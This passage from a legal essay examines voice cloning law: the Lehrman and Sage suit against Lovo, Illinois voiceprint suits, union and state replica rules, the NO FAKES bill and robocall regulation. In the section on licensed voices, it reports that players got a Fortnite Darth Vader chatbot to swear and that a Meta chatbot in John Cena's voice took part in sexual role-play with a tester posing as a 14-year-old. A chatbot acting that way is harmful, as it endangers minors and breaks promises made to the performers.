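*Waits* protected the singer's voice but not his style. That distinction is harder to apply now that speech models can reproduce timbre and prosody separately. A rule that protected only timbre would let a company copy everything else about a presenter. It would be better to consider the voice as a whole and ask whether people who know the presenter believe they are hearing him. A general public-radio manner would not lead them to believe this, but a close copy of his timing, catchphrases and tone could.

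### People who are not famous

Most voice actors cannot satisfy the *Midler* test because the public does not know their voices. Section 3344 protects any person, famous or not, but the Ninth Circuit reads it as not covering imitations. An unknown narrator could therefore sue a company that put her recordings in an advertisement without permission, and perhaps one that cloned her voice. She would have little chance against a company that hired another actor to imitate her.

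The reason for the difference is that imitating an unknown person doesn't give a company the audience recognition that Ford's advertising agency wanted from Midler's voice. But recognition is only part of a voice's value. A publisher that can produce audiobooks in a narrator's voice may stop hiring her even if no listener has ever heard her name.

Waiving the fame requirement for all imitations would make the problem of natural soundalikes much worse, because ordinary voices resemble many others. A waiver limited to cases where a company has copied an identifiable person's recordings would mostly avoid this problem, because it would not affect actors who merely sound similar. Even then, a little-known narrator who sued under § 3344 might recover only $750, and could owe the company's legal fees if she lost. Her contract is likely to protect her better than her right of publicity.

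## Recordings, contracts and consent

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are little-known voice actors, so they would struggle to win a case like Midler's. But when they sued the voice-cloning company Lovo in May 2024, they had written promises about how their recordings would be used. Lovo had also told their lawyers that it made two synthetic voices from those recordings. So their case depends less on how alike the voices sound than on which recordings Lovo used and what it had permission to do with them.

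### Two jobs on Fiverr

J. Paul Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025), the main ruling in the case so far, sets out the actors' allegations about how Lovo hired them. In October 2019 a customer called "tomlsg", whom the actors identify as Lovo co-founder Tom Lee, approached Sage on the freelance marketplace Fiverr. When she asked about the recordings, he told her that they were test scripts for radio advertisements, that nobody outside would hear them and that he needed no rights. Lovo paid her $400. Seven months later a Lovo employee, also using a pseudonym, hired Lehrman to record for "research purposes only" and, at his request, guaranteed that the scripts would have no other use. Lehrman delivered 104 recordings for $1,200, or about $11.50 each, according to Pollock Cohen's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Sixth Cause of Action* (2025), a brief by the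 actors' lawyers.

In July 2023, Lehrman and Sage listened to a podcast about the Hollywood writers' strike and heard a synthetic narrator that sounded just like Lehrman. Lovo had been selling clones of both their voices, Lehrman's as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". The company had also played Sage's real voice beside the clone in a presentation to investors.

Lovo replied to the actors' lawyers that it had full permission, that the two voices were unpopular and that it had removed them. The actors dispute all of this. They allege in their brief that Kyle Snow was the software's default voice from 2021 to September 2023, and that Lovo promoted it as the platform's fourth-best voice.

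### Which claims survived

Lovo asked the federal court in New York to dismiss every claim. In July 2025 Judge Oetken let some of them proceed, assuming for the moment that the actors' account was true.

The contract claims survived. New York law requires a signed document for agreements that nobody can complete within a year, and Lovo argued that a few chat messages from pseudonymous accounts did not qualify. Oetken held that they could, since they covered the recordings, the price and the restrictions on use. Fiverr's standard terms also helped the actors. A customer who buys a voice recording there gets only basic rights and must pay extra to use it in advertising, which Lovo conceded it had not done. Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami, in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning*, consider this part of the ruling notable for accepting the way people now do business online.

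A contract binds only the people who made it. If Lovo had passed the recordings to another company, the actors could not have sued that company for breaking Lovo's promises. New York's right of publicity would still have applied. Sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law forbid anyone to use a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent, even if the person is not famous.

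Lovo argued that this law did not cover clones of living people, because in 2021 the legislature had added a rule about digital replicas of the dead without mentioning the living. Oetken answered that New York's courts already treated computer-generated images of living people as covered, so the legislature had no need to add them. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "picture". Giving the clones invented names did not exempt Lovo from the law either.

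The deadline for suing was a bigger threat to the actors' case. People usually have one year from first publication to sue under this law, and Lovo had published the clones well over a year before the actors sued. But Oetken thought each new clip might count as a fresh publication, because the software kept producing new speech. Otherwise a company could publish a clone of a narrator's voice and, if she didn't notice within a year, sell it indefinitely.

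The consumer-protection claims survived because Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights to its voices. If the actors are right, a subscriber who used the Kyle Snow voice in an advertisement could be liable to Lehrman, so Lovo sold its customers less than it promised. These claims protect the people who bought the voice but not those who listened to the podcast.

Trademark law did not help the actors. Tom Waits had won a false-endorsement claim, but Oetken reasoned that Lehrman's clients buy his voice as a product, whereas a trademark identifies who made a product. He compared the case to one about a calendar with photographs of the baseball player Babe Ruth. Ruth was recognisable, but the photographs were part of the calendar's contents and did not identify its publisher.

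Oetken also worried about actors who naturally sound alike. Trademark infringement doesn't require intent, so on the plaintiffs' theory a new actor whose voice happened to resemble Sage's could be liable just for doing voice work. This is a good reason to prefer the publicity claim, which depends on Lovo having copied these two people.

The actors say Lovo lied to them, but their fraud claim failed for two reasons. In New York, fraud damages cover money the victim lost, not money she might otherwise have earned, and a promise that someone never meant to keep is normally a matter for contract law. Sage could sue over the clip in the investor presentation because copyright protected her recording, but it did not protect either actor against new speech in a similar voice.

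### Copying recordings to train a model

Oetken dismissed the claim that Lovo infringed copyright by training its software on the recordings, but only because the actors had not explained what training was. He invited them to try again, and they did on July 31, 2025.

The new complaint alleges that Lovo turned the recordings into spectrograms and trained its model in one of two ways. Lovo either trained the model until a second model could no longer tell the synthetic speech from the real recordings, or adjusted it to make the actors' recordings as probable as possible. The actors say that both methods copy the recordings hundreds of thousands of times, and that Lovo built a separate neural network for each actor.

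Lovo (2025) asked the judge to dismiss this claim too. It argued that the alleged copying was really the creation of output, which he had already found lawful. It also argued that any copying was trivial and was protected by fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. In a later filing, Lovo called the claim "conclusory, speculative, and factually unmoored".

The actors should be able to prove that Lovo copied something, since training a model on a recording requires loading it into a computer. Fair use is harder to predict. The actors' lawyers argue that the clones compete directly with them, since Lovo sells voice-overs to people who would otherwise hire voice actors. Most authors face less direct competition from a chatbot trained on their books. But copyright protects the market for the recordings themselves, and few customers would have wanted to buy Sage's recordings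 of test scripts. She mainly lost future work, which her other claims address more directly.

The latest available report, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a chart of American lawsuits, listed the case with no outcome on August 31. No court appears to have decided whether Lovo broke its promises or whether its training was fair use. In a similar case, the audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett accused ElevenLabs, another voice-cloning company, of building two of its stock voices from their recordings. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Status of all 51 copyright lawsuits v. AI* (2025) notes that the parties settled, so that case will not answer these questions either.

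### The Illinois voiceprint suits

Lehrman and Sage had dealt with the company that cloned their voices. In May 2026, a group of Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine lawsuits against companies that, they say, took recordings of their voices without any dealings with them. The defendants are Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung.

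Marin, Rogers and colleagues' *Complaint* (2026) is against Google. The plaintiffs include Carol Marin, a Chicago broadcaster for five decades; Yohance Lacour, whose podcast won a Pulitzer Prize; and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks. They sue under Illinois's right of publicity and its 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act. Under the Act, they don't need to show that any Google product sounds like them.

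The act protects fingerprints, face and eye scans, and voiceprints. Before a company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a policy for destroying the data, and may not sell or profit from it. A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. For 10,000 people, the total would be $10 million to $50 million.

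The act does not define a voiceprint. An ordinary recording presumably isn't one, because otherwise anyone who kept a voicemail message would need a written release. So the plaintiffs have to show that Google's training extracted something more from their recordings. They argue that a model like Google's AudioLM, which learns to predict acoustic tokens, stores the speakers' identifying features in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They allege, without direct evidence so far, that Google trained its commercial models this way.

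AudioLM's success at imitating strangers does show that its tokens held enough information to tell people apart, but it doesn't follow that a finished model holds a separate voiceprint of Marin. Training on her recordings would have adjusted the same parameters as training on hundreds of thousands of hours of other people's speech. Lertpetchpun and colleagues found voices from the training data harder to suppress than others, which is some evidence that models retain traces of individual speakers, but a trace may be too faint to identify anyone.

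The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if Google's records showed that it had computed a speaker embedding for each recording or sorted the recordings by speaker. Some developers do both. Either process measures a voice to distinguish one person from another, which is close to the ordinary meaning of a voiceprint. Either would also count as collection when it took place, whatever the finished model contained.

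An older case, *Delgado v. Meta*, concerns how closely voice data must be tied to a person. An Illinois woman accuses Meta of collecting voiceprints from users of its Messenger service. In June 2026 a federal judge in California refused to throw out her claims (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle*, 2026). According to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, the judge found that the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her.

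In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled that numerical descriptions of faces fell outside the Illinois law because Meta could not use them to identify anyone. A company may therefore be liable if it is capable of identifying a speaker from its data, even if it never tried. Broadcasters may have stronger claims than Messenger users, because a file of Marin's news reports probably came with her name, whereas a speaker embedding of an unknown caller identifies nobody until someone compares it with a labelled recording. The Illinois judges do not have to follow the California rulings, but they may find them persuasive.

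They do have to follow the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois. Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit* reported that in August 2026 the court upheld the dismissal of a biometric suit by Samsung phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data. Google has its own speech models, so the argument in Marin's case would be over whether a model contains her data.

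In late July, Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss the suits against them, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). The judges do not appear to have ruled on these motions by early December. An obvious defence is that the act covers only conduct that took place mainly in Illinois, and the companies probably trained their models elsewhere.

In September a California judge dismissed a man's claim that Meta's messaging services captured his voiceprint, because he had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he opened his account, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*. Kimery (2026) notes in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* that a separate case under the Illinois act continues. Google would find it harder to use this defence against Marin. She may well have a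 Google account, but it would be odd to treat opening one as licensing five decades of broadcasts, and the Illinois act requires notice of a specific purpose.

The plaintiffs want Google to destroy the models or retrain them without their voices. That could cost Google far more than the damages. A court might hesitate to order it for seven people whose recordings made up a tiny part of the training data, but the threat gives the companies a reason to settle.

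### What a speaker should agree to

Marin and her colleagues point out that Google does ask for consent when a customer makes a custom voice. The speaker must record a statement that she owns the voice and lets Google build a synthetic model of it. Comparing this with a general model is not quite fair, because only the custom voice is meant to sound like one particular person. But even the custom-voice statement is limited on its own. It shows that the speaker was present and willing, but it doesn't cover where people will hear her, for how long, or what she will earn.

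If a museum wants to use a narrator's voice for its audio guides, her contract should name the guides and languages, and state whether the museum may also use her voice to raise money or pass it to a supplier. The contract should separate permission to clone her voice from permission to train a general speech model on her recordings, because that model could help produce thousands of voices unrelated to the museum.

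A flat fee makes sense for a fixed script, but a clone can read any number of scripts, and a narrator paid a flat fee earns nothing more however widely it is used, as Susan Bennett discovered with Siri. Payment for each year of use, or for each hour of speech, would give the narrator a share if the guides became popular. It would also give the museum a reason to stop using her voice when the guides no longer needed it.

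The right to withdraw is harder to write into a contract. The museum can delete the clone and stop producing new speech within a day, and it can replace the old guides at its next update. But if a supplier has trained a general model on her voice, removing its influence is hard. The contract should therefore say which of these will happen if she withdraws, and she should assume that consent to general training is permanent. The museum also needs to know where her recordings went. Yelovets, in *When a voice becomes data*, argues that the Illinois litigation shows why companies need records of how they collect, use, share and delete voice data.

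Finally, actors turn down jobs for political parties, casinos, pornography and rivals of their regular clients. Lehrman and Sage's lawyers count the loss of this choice among the actors' injuries, since any Lovo subscriber could generate speech in their voices. A list of banned subjects would restore some of that choice, provided that the company checks what its customers generate.

Famous performers can bargain for such terms. Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey agreed in 2025 to let ElevenLabs replicate their voices (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*). A freelancer on Fiverr has much less leverage. Lehrman asked all the right questions and got clear answers, but by his account it didn't help.

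### A union agreement and a California law

Video game actors got their terms by striking. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen and voice performers, began a strike against the major game companies in July 2024, largely over AI, and suspended it in June 2025. Its members approved a new agreement the next month, with about 95 percent in favour.

Under the agreement, a company needs a performer's consent to use a digital replica and must disclose how it intends to use it. The performer generally earns at least as much as she would for doing the same work in person. If the company puts the replica into a chatbot that generates its lines during the game, the minimum is seven and a half times the usual rate. Performers can also suspend their consent to new material during a strike, so that a company can't wait out the strike by using their replicas to do the work.

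California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, covers far more people but protects them less. It applies to contract clauses that let a company use a digital replica in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union agreement that dealt with them.

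The law would help an actor who signed away her voice "for any purpose, in any medium" without advice. But the same clause could still be enforced if a lawyer had negotiated it and the contract stated its terms clearly. A specific clause could be enforced even if she had no lawyer and the pay was very low. The law sets no minimum fee or time limit and gives her no right to withdraw. It improves the chances that she knows what she is signing, while the union agreement also improves what she gets in return.

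Neither would have helped Lehrman and Sage much, even if it had applied to them. Both deal mainly with what a company may get a performer to agree to, while the two actors allege that Lovo ignored the terms they had agreed to.

### When a licensed voice misbehaves

In May 2025 Epic Games added Darth Vader to its game *Fortnite* as a character who could talk with players. A Google model generated his replies, and an ElevenLabs model produced the speech in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the previous September. Jones had agreed in 2022 to let Lucasfilm, the maker of *Star Wars*, recreate his Vader voice from old recordings, and his family approved the *Fortnite* version.

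Players soon got Vader to swear, and Epic said it fixed the problem within half an hour. SAG-AFTRA then filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes between unions and employers. The union supported the right of performers and their estates to license replicas, but objected that Epic had, without bargaining, replaced union work, including the work of living actors who imitate Jones's Vader in games.

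No contract with Jones's family could solve the problem for the actors who lost work, because they were not party to it. Ordinary consent is also inadequate here, because nobody can read a chatbot's lines in advance as an actor can read a film script. Jones's family could only approve a character, a set of limits and a company's promise to enforce them.

Meta paid celebrities including Judi Dench, Kristen Bell and the wrestler and actor John Cena for the use of their voices in its chatbots. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had assured them it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations. The newspaper's testers found that it had not. A chatbot using Cena's voice took part in sexual role-play with a tester who had said she was a 14-year-old girl.

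Meta called the testing manufactured and unrepresentative, and said that sexual content made up 0.02 percent of the responses its chatbots gave to users under 18 over 30 days. Even so, it blocked sexual role-play for accounts registered to minors and restricted explicit conversations in the celebrities' voices. A low rate is some defence if the concern is how often users encounter the problem, but not much of one if a performer was told it wouldn't happen. Meta's changes also suggest that it could have done more beforehand.

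The performers had consented to the voice clones and Meta had paid them, but Meta still wronged them if it broke its assurances. A child in such a conversation would have suffered a separate and more serious wrong, which Cena had no right to permit. Better terms in his contract might incidentally have protected the child, but only if Meta had followed them.

### A voice returned to its owner

Consent is much simpler when the person copied is also the person who uses the clone. Alexis Bogan, a young woman from Rhode Island, had surgery in 2023 to remove a brain tumour, and afterwards even her family struggled to understand her speech. Her doctors arranged for her to use OpenAI's speech model Voice Engine and gave it 15 seconds of audio from a cooking video she had made at school. According to the Associated Press, which reported her story in 2024, she could then type words into a phone app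 and play them in something close to her old voice.

Bogan had not recorded the cooking video for this purpose, just as Sage had not recorded her test scripts to sell a clone. Unlike Sage, Bogan later agreed to the new use and decides what the clone says, so nobody has to guess which words she would refuse to speak.

People who know they may lose their speech can prepare by voice banking, or recording themselves while they still speak clearly. Apple's Personal Voice at first needed 150 recorded phrases but has needed only ten since 2025, which matters to people whose illness makes speaking tiring.

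These users still need some contractual protection. An actor worries that a company will keep using her clone after she has told it to stop, while a patient may worry more that the company will close the service, raise the price or lose the file, leaving her without her voice again. The patient's agreement should let her keep a working copy and should say who may use it after she dies.

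## American laws on digital replicas and voice fraud

Digital replica laws give people a right over realistic computer-made copies of their voices and faces, even against companies they have never dealt with. These laws try to fill a gap left by contracts, which don't protect a narrator from a stranger who clones her voice from a podcast, and by the rule in *Midler*, which protects only widely known voices.

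A law on digital replicas has to define what counts as a replica, who owns the right, what other people may not do, which uses are exempt and what the penalties are. The laws of Tennessee, New York and California differ on these points, and Congress has not yet passed a general law. The most detailed proposal is the Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S. 4591).

### What the NO FAKES bill would protect

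The bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. It must appear in a recording, image, film or transmission in which that person did not perform, or in which the fundamental character of their performance has been changed. A human impression is therefore not a digital replica, however good it is, so Ula Hedwig's singing in the Ford commercial would not have counted as one.

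Everyone, famous or not, would have the right. People could license their voices but could not sell the right itself during their lifetimes, and creditors could not take it in a bankruptcy. Heirs would keep the right for 10 years after the person's death. They could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, as long as the voice was still in authorized public use. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved counts the continued sale of a recording as such use, so a popular singer's heirs could probably renew for decades.

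A licence from a living adult could last no more than 10 years. It would have to be written, signed and reasonably specific about the intended uses. For a child, the limit would be five years, a court would have to approve the licence, and it would end when the child turned 18. Union agreements that deal with replicas would be exempt from these limits. Recordings made under a licence could stay in use after it ended. For example, a museum with a narrator's clone could keep playing its old audio guides, but would presumably need a new licence before using the clone to record more.

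The bill would forbid making an unauthorized replica available to the public. Someone who cloned a colleague's voice at home and never shared the result would not break this rule. A company would be liable only if it knew it was using an unauthorized replica, or deliberately avoided finding out.

News reports, documentaries, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses would be exempt. A documentary would lose its exemption if it gave the false impression that the person had taken part. None of these exemptions would cover sexually explicit replicas.

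Under the bill, a company could be liable for an unauthorized replica even if it told every listener that the voice was synthetic and that the person copied had not agreed to it. The bill would protect the person copied but not the listener, because a licensed voice that misled people would still comply.

### Toolmakers and platforms

The bill would also forbid distributing a product if it is designed mainly to make unauthorized replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", if it has little other commercial use, or if its maker promotes it for that purpose. A website that offered a Taylor Swift voice generator without her permission would clearly be covered.

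By contrast, the maker of a service that clones whatever sample a customer uploads has no particular person in mind, and the bill does not hold that maker liable for the replicas customers make. This protects useful services, including those that restore patients' voices, but a victim has to find and sue the customer.

Platforms that host other people's uploads would have to remove the material as soon as technically and practically feasible after receiving a valid notice. For comparison, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which is already law, gives websites 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

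Sites such as YouTube would also have to remove later uploads that matched the file's digital fingerprint, a code computed from its contents. This would stop people from reposting the same fake, but not from generating a new sentence in the same cloned voice, because the new file would have a different fingerprint. The bill imposes no general duty to search for replicas.

The most important change in the 2026 bill, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), is a counter-notice that lets the person who posted the material object to its removal. Earlier versions gave that person no formal way to object. The procedure is modeled on American copyright law. The person who posted the material must explain why the removal was a mistake, swear to it under penalty of perjury, give an address and telephone number, and agree to face a lawsuit in federal court. The platform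 sends the counter-notice to the complainant. It may then restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the complainant sues.

A complainant can sign electronically, but the person objecting must sign on paper in front of a notary. An anonymous satirist who objected would also have to tell the person she satirized where she lives. Even then, the platform could decide not to restore her work.

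Someone who knowingly sent a false notice or counter-notice would owe at least $25,000. A sender who didn't consider in good faith whether, for example, a recording was satire would be treated as making a knowing misrepresentation. These rules should discourage companies from sending thousands of unchecked automated complaints.

A private individual would owe at least $5,000 per work for an unauthorized replica, and most companies would owe at least $25,000. A platform that had made no good-faith effort to follow the rules could owe up to $750,000 per work. A victim could instead claim her actual losses plus the defendant's profits if the total were higher. She would also recover her legal fees if she won, and would owe the other side's only if she had sued in bad faith. These terms would be much better for an unknown narrator than California's § 3344, which sets a $750 minimum and could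 require her to pay the company's legal fees if she lost.

The bill does not define a work, which matters for software that generates speech continuously. If each of a million NotebookLM podcasts were a separate work, the minimum damages would be $25 billion. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result, as the California court did in *Miller*.

### Why the bill has stalled

The 2026 bill is the fourth version, counting a 2023 draft. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, led its introduction on May 20. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously by voice vote on June 18, as Donaldson (2026) reported for the law firm Holland & Knight. But four members, including Ted Cruz, had concerns, mostly about free speech, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

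OpenAI and YouTube, which Google owns, support the bill, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The bill protects the makers of general-purpose tools and gives platforms a clear way to avoid liability, which may explain the companies' support despite the disputes over Sky and NotebookLM. The National Association of Voice Actors and the National Association of Broadcasters also support it.

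The Trump administration then tried to negotiate a block on state AI laws in exchange for passing NO FAKES and two sets of rules on online safety, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026). Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that Cruz later told President Trump the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate.

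On September 30 Blackburn asked the Senate to pass NO FAKES by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. Cruz blocked it, though he offered to work with her on the text. Coons complained that the bill had already been through hearings and committee revisions and was the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz objected again on November 17.

The Senate does not appear to have passed the bill by early December. Cruz's objections block only passage by unanimous consent, so the Senate's leaders could still schedule an ordinary vote. But this Congress ends in early January 2027, and if the bill has not passed by then, it will have to be reintroduced.

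### Tennessee, New York and California

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act took effect in July 2024, and the NO FAKES bill borrows from it. The Tennessee act defines a voice to include a person's actual voice and a simulation of it, if people can readily identify the sound and attribute it to that person. The simulation doesn't have to come from a computer, so the act could cover a human soundalike. The Ninth Circuit held that § 3344 doesn't cover soundalikes, and NO FAKES wouldn't cover them either.

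The ELVIS Act also makes a company liable for distributing software whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorization. Unlike NO FAKES, the act doesn't require the software to target specifically identified people, so a plaintiff could try to use it against a general cloning service. The service would probably win if most of its customers cloned their own voices or had permission.

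California and New York wrote their replica statutes mainly to protect people who have died. California's AB 1836, in force since January 2025, prohibits using a replica of a dead person's voice in a film or sound recording without the heirs' consent. The protection lasts for 70 years after death and covers only people whose voice or other identity had commercial value when they died. Violators are liable for at least $10,000. New York's protection lasts for 40 years after death and covers performers who lived in the state. New York strengthened its rules on heirs' consent in December 2025.

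Living people in both states have to rely mostly on older laws, so a living narrator's claim over a synthetic performance can be less clear than a dead film star's. In New York, these laws are the sections of the Civil Rights Law that Lehrman and Sage used against Lovo, and in California they are § 3344 and the common law.

Under NO FAKES, the law would still vary from state to state. The bill would override state claims about digital replicas in "an expressive work", but not claims that already existed on January 2, 2025. The ELVIS Act, the *Midler* rule and AB 1836, which took effect one day before the cut-off, would therefore survive, but New York's changes of December 2025 might not. States could also still pass laws on sexual and election-related replicas.

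The bill does not define an expressive work either. A film is plainly one, but if an assistant's answer about train times is not, states could still pass new laws on assistants' voices. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, complained to Roll Call that the bill would not deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors had promised, and the bill's text justifies that complaint.

### Two voices tested against the bill

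Suppose a company clones a little-known narrator from her audiobooks and sells the clone under an invented name, as Lovo allegedly did with Linnea Sage. The clone is new, computer-generated and realistic, and she has not authorized it. But it may not be "readily identifiable" as her voice, since most customers have never heard of her. The bill doesn't specify who has to be able to identify it, or how easily.

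The company could argue that a voice is identifiable only if ordinary listeners recognize it, but that reading would defeat much of the bill's purpose. Coons has said that the bill should protect both Tom Hanks and an eighth-grader in Wilmington. The sponsors also cite a fake recording of a Baltimore high-school principal making racist remarks. Presumably few people outside his community knew his voice, which suggests that recognition by people who know the speaker should be enough.

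The bill's text gives some support to this wider reading. Under an amendment the committee adopted, a company is not liable if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and either the person has no public recognition or the voice has no commercial value. An exception for unknown people would hardly be needed if only famous people could be readily identifiable. The resemblance to the narrator is not coincidental, because the company made the voice from her recordings, so the bill probably covers her. She would have three years to sue from when she discovered the clone or should have discovered it.

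Blending would weaken her case because, as Tang and Groh found, it makes each contributor harder to recognize. A company could use her recordings, average her voice with nine others, and produce a voice that isn't readily identifiable as hers.

Suppose a company hires an actor who naturally sounds like a film star, trains an assistant on the actor's recordings with the actor's full consent, and never mentions the star. OpenAI describes Sky this way. The assistant's speech is computer-generated, and the star did not perform it. If enough people readily identify the voice as the star's, it could count as a digital replica of her even though the company never used her recordings.

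The bill may go further than *Midler*, which requires deliberate imitation. Its protection for purely coincidental resemblance does not apply when the person is publicly known and the voice has commercial value. Such a person could therefore object to a resemblance that everyone agreed was accidental. The company could not rely on a disclaimer that any resemblance was coincidental, because under the bill such a disclaimer is not evidence of coincidence.

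The company could still defend itself by arguing that it did not know the voice was an unauthorized replica. If the star's lawyers wrote to say that it was, the company might sincerely disagree, since it had hired somebody else. It is unclear how much a complaint would have to prove before the company had actual knowledge. A company that is not an online service could also avoid liability by withdrawing the voice promptly once it knew, so a cautious one might give up a voice it was entitled to use.

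The other defence is the bill's protection for toolmakers. A company is not liable for replicas "by virtue of" distributing a product, unless the product is one of the forbidden kinds. An assistant is not designed mainly to reproduce a specifically identified star, so the company could argue that it is protected even when the assistant speaks in a voice the company chose. The star would reply that she was suing over the company's own transmission of the voice, not over what customers did with a tool. Her reading fits the provision's purpose better, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

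The actor also has a right in her own voice, and she has licensed it. The bill has no rule for a voice that is readily identifiable as two people, only one of whom agreed. If the star could always block the use, actors like the one behind Sky would lose work that *Midler* would allow. Congress could fix this by excusing natural resemblance to anyone, famous or not, unless the company sought the likeness or used it in promotion.

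### Free speech

Cruz asked on the Senate floor whether the bill might cover satire such as *The Onion*'s, or AI-generated images and videos like those Trump shares on social media. Blackburn answered that it would not threaten free speech and presented it as a way to fight online scams that would plainly be illegal offline.

The sponsors can point to the exemption for satire and parody, which would probably protect an obvious joke in court. It is harder to predict how a judge would treat an AI video in which a politician's opponent appears to say something foolish but plausible. The exemption covers uses "consistent with the public interest in bona fide" satire, and a judge would have to decide which satire is bona fide. A politician might also call something parody even though many viewers took it for a real recording.

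Most disputes would never reach a judge. A platform that removed a parody by mistake would risk little, while one that left up an unlawful replica could owe money. NetChoice argues that this would encourage platforms to remove lawful material. The bill reduces this incentive by limiting a registered platform's liability to actual damages if it had an objectively reasonable belief that the material was not a replica. But removing the material would usually still be cheaper than arguing about it.

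The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) objects more broadly that replicas can be protected speech, including in art and political commentary, and that laws against fraud and defamation already deal with the harmful ones. This argument is persuasive for a fake confession or a swindle, but it does not address the harm to a narrator whose clone reads harmless advertisements under an invented name. Nobody has lied about her, and the listeners may get exactly what they expected, yet the company has still used her voice to take work from her.

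Blackburn's argument about scams is weaker than it sounds. The bill forbids making a replica available to the public, and a scammer who plays a cloned voice to one victim may not be doing that. Scammers are also already committing fraud, so the threat of a civil lawsuit is unlikely to deter them. The main reason for the bill is to protect people whose voices companies copy and sell. A law limited to products that speak in cloned voices could protect them without most of the takedown system, which is the bill's main danger to free speech.

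### Robocalls and impersonation

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It urged them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the call. It mainly wronged the listeners, whom it could have tricked into skipping the primary.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls, responded in February by ruling that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers generally need the recipient's consent to use such a voice, except in emergencies and some other cases. A recipient can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully.

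The ruling applies whether or not the voice resembles a real person. A company could break the law by telephoning people who had not agreed to the calls, even if it had licensed a star's voice or used a voice that belonged to nobody. But the ruling covers only calls that a business makes, so it does not apply when a customer telephones an airline and an AI agent answers, or when someone talks to an assistant in an app.

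The commission fined Kramer $6 million for the Biden call in September 2024, but under a separate law against falsifying caller ID. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

The ruling appears to remain in force, but it now carries less weight in private lawsuits. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges do not have to accept the commission's interpretation of the 1991 law. Most judges would probably still agree that a cloned voice is "artificial" in the ordinary sense of the word. The commission also proposed in 2024 requiring callers to disclose their use of AI at the start of a call, but it does not appear to have adopted the proposal.

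The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has had a rule against impersonating governments, businesses and their officers since April 2024. A fraudster who clones a bank executive's voice to obtain a transfer breaks this rule and may face heavy civil penalties. The rule forbids false claims of identity made by any method, so it covers cloned voices even though it does not mention AI.

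The rule does not protect private individuals from impersonation. In February 2024 the commission proposed to add them, and to cover companies that supplied tools when they knew or had reason to know that customers would use them for unlawful impersonation. The proposal would have put more responsibility on voice-cloning services than NO FAKES does. The commission does not appear to have adopted it, so someone who clones a stranger's voice to ask that person's mother for money may be guilty of fraud but does not break the rule.

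## Voice rights in Europe, China and India

Few countries have anything like the American right of publicity, but people elsewhere can often object when a company copies their voice. German and Chinese courts treat a voice as part of a person's dignity. European data protection law treats a recording as the speaker's personal data. Indian judges have mostly protected the commercial value of fame, and British judges stop traders from misleading customers. The legal basis matters most to unknown actors, because they have dignity and personal data to protect but no famous voice to exploit.

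### A voice actor in Beijing

A Chinese voice actor surnamed Yin heard her own voice in short online videos she had never voiced. She traced it to an app that sold the voice under the name "Moxiaoxuan", according to SHINE's *Voice actor compensated US$34,000 in China's first AI infringement case*. She sued five companies in the Beijing Internet Court, which ruled for her on April 23, 2024.

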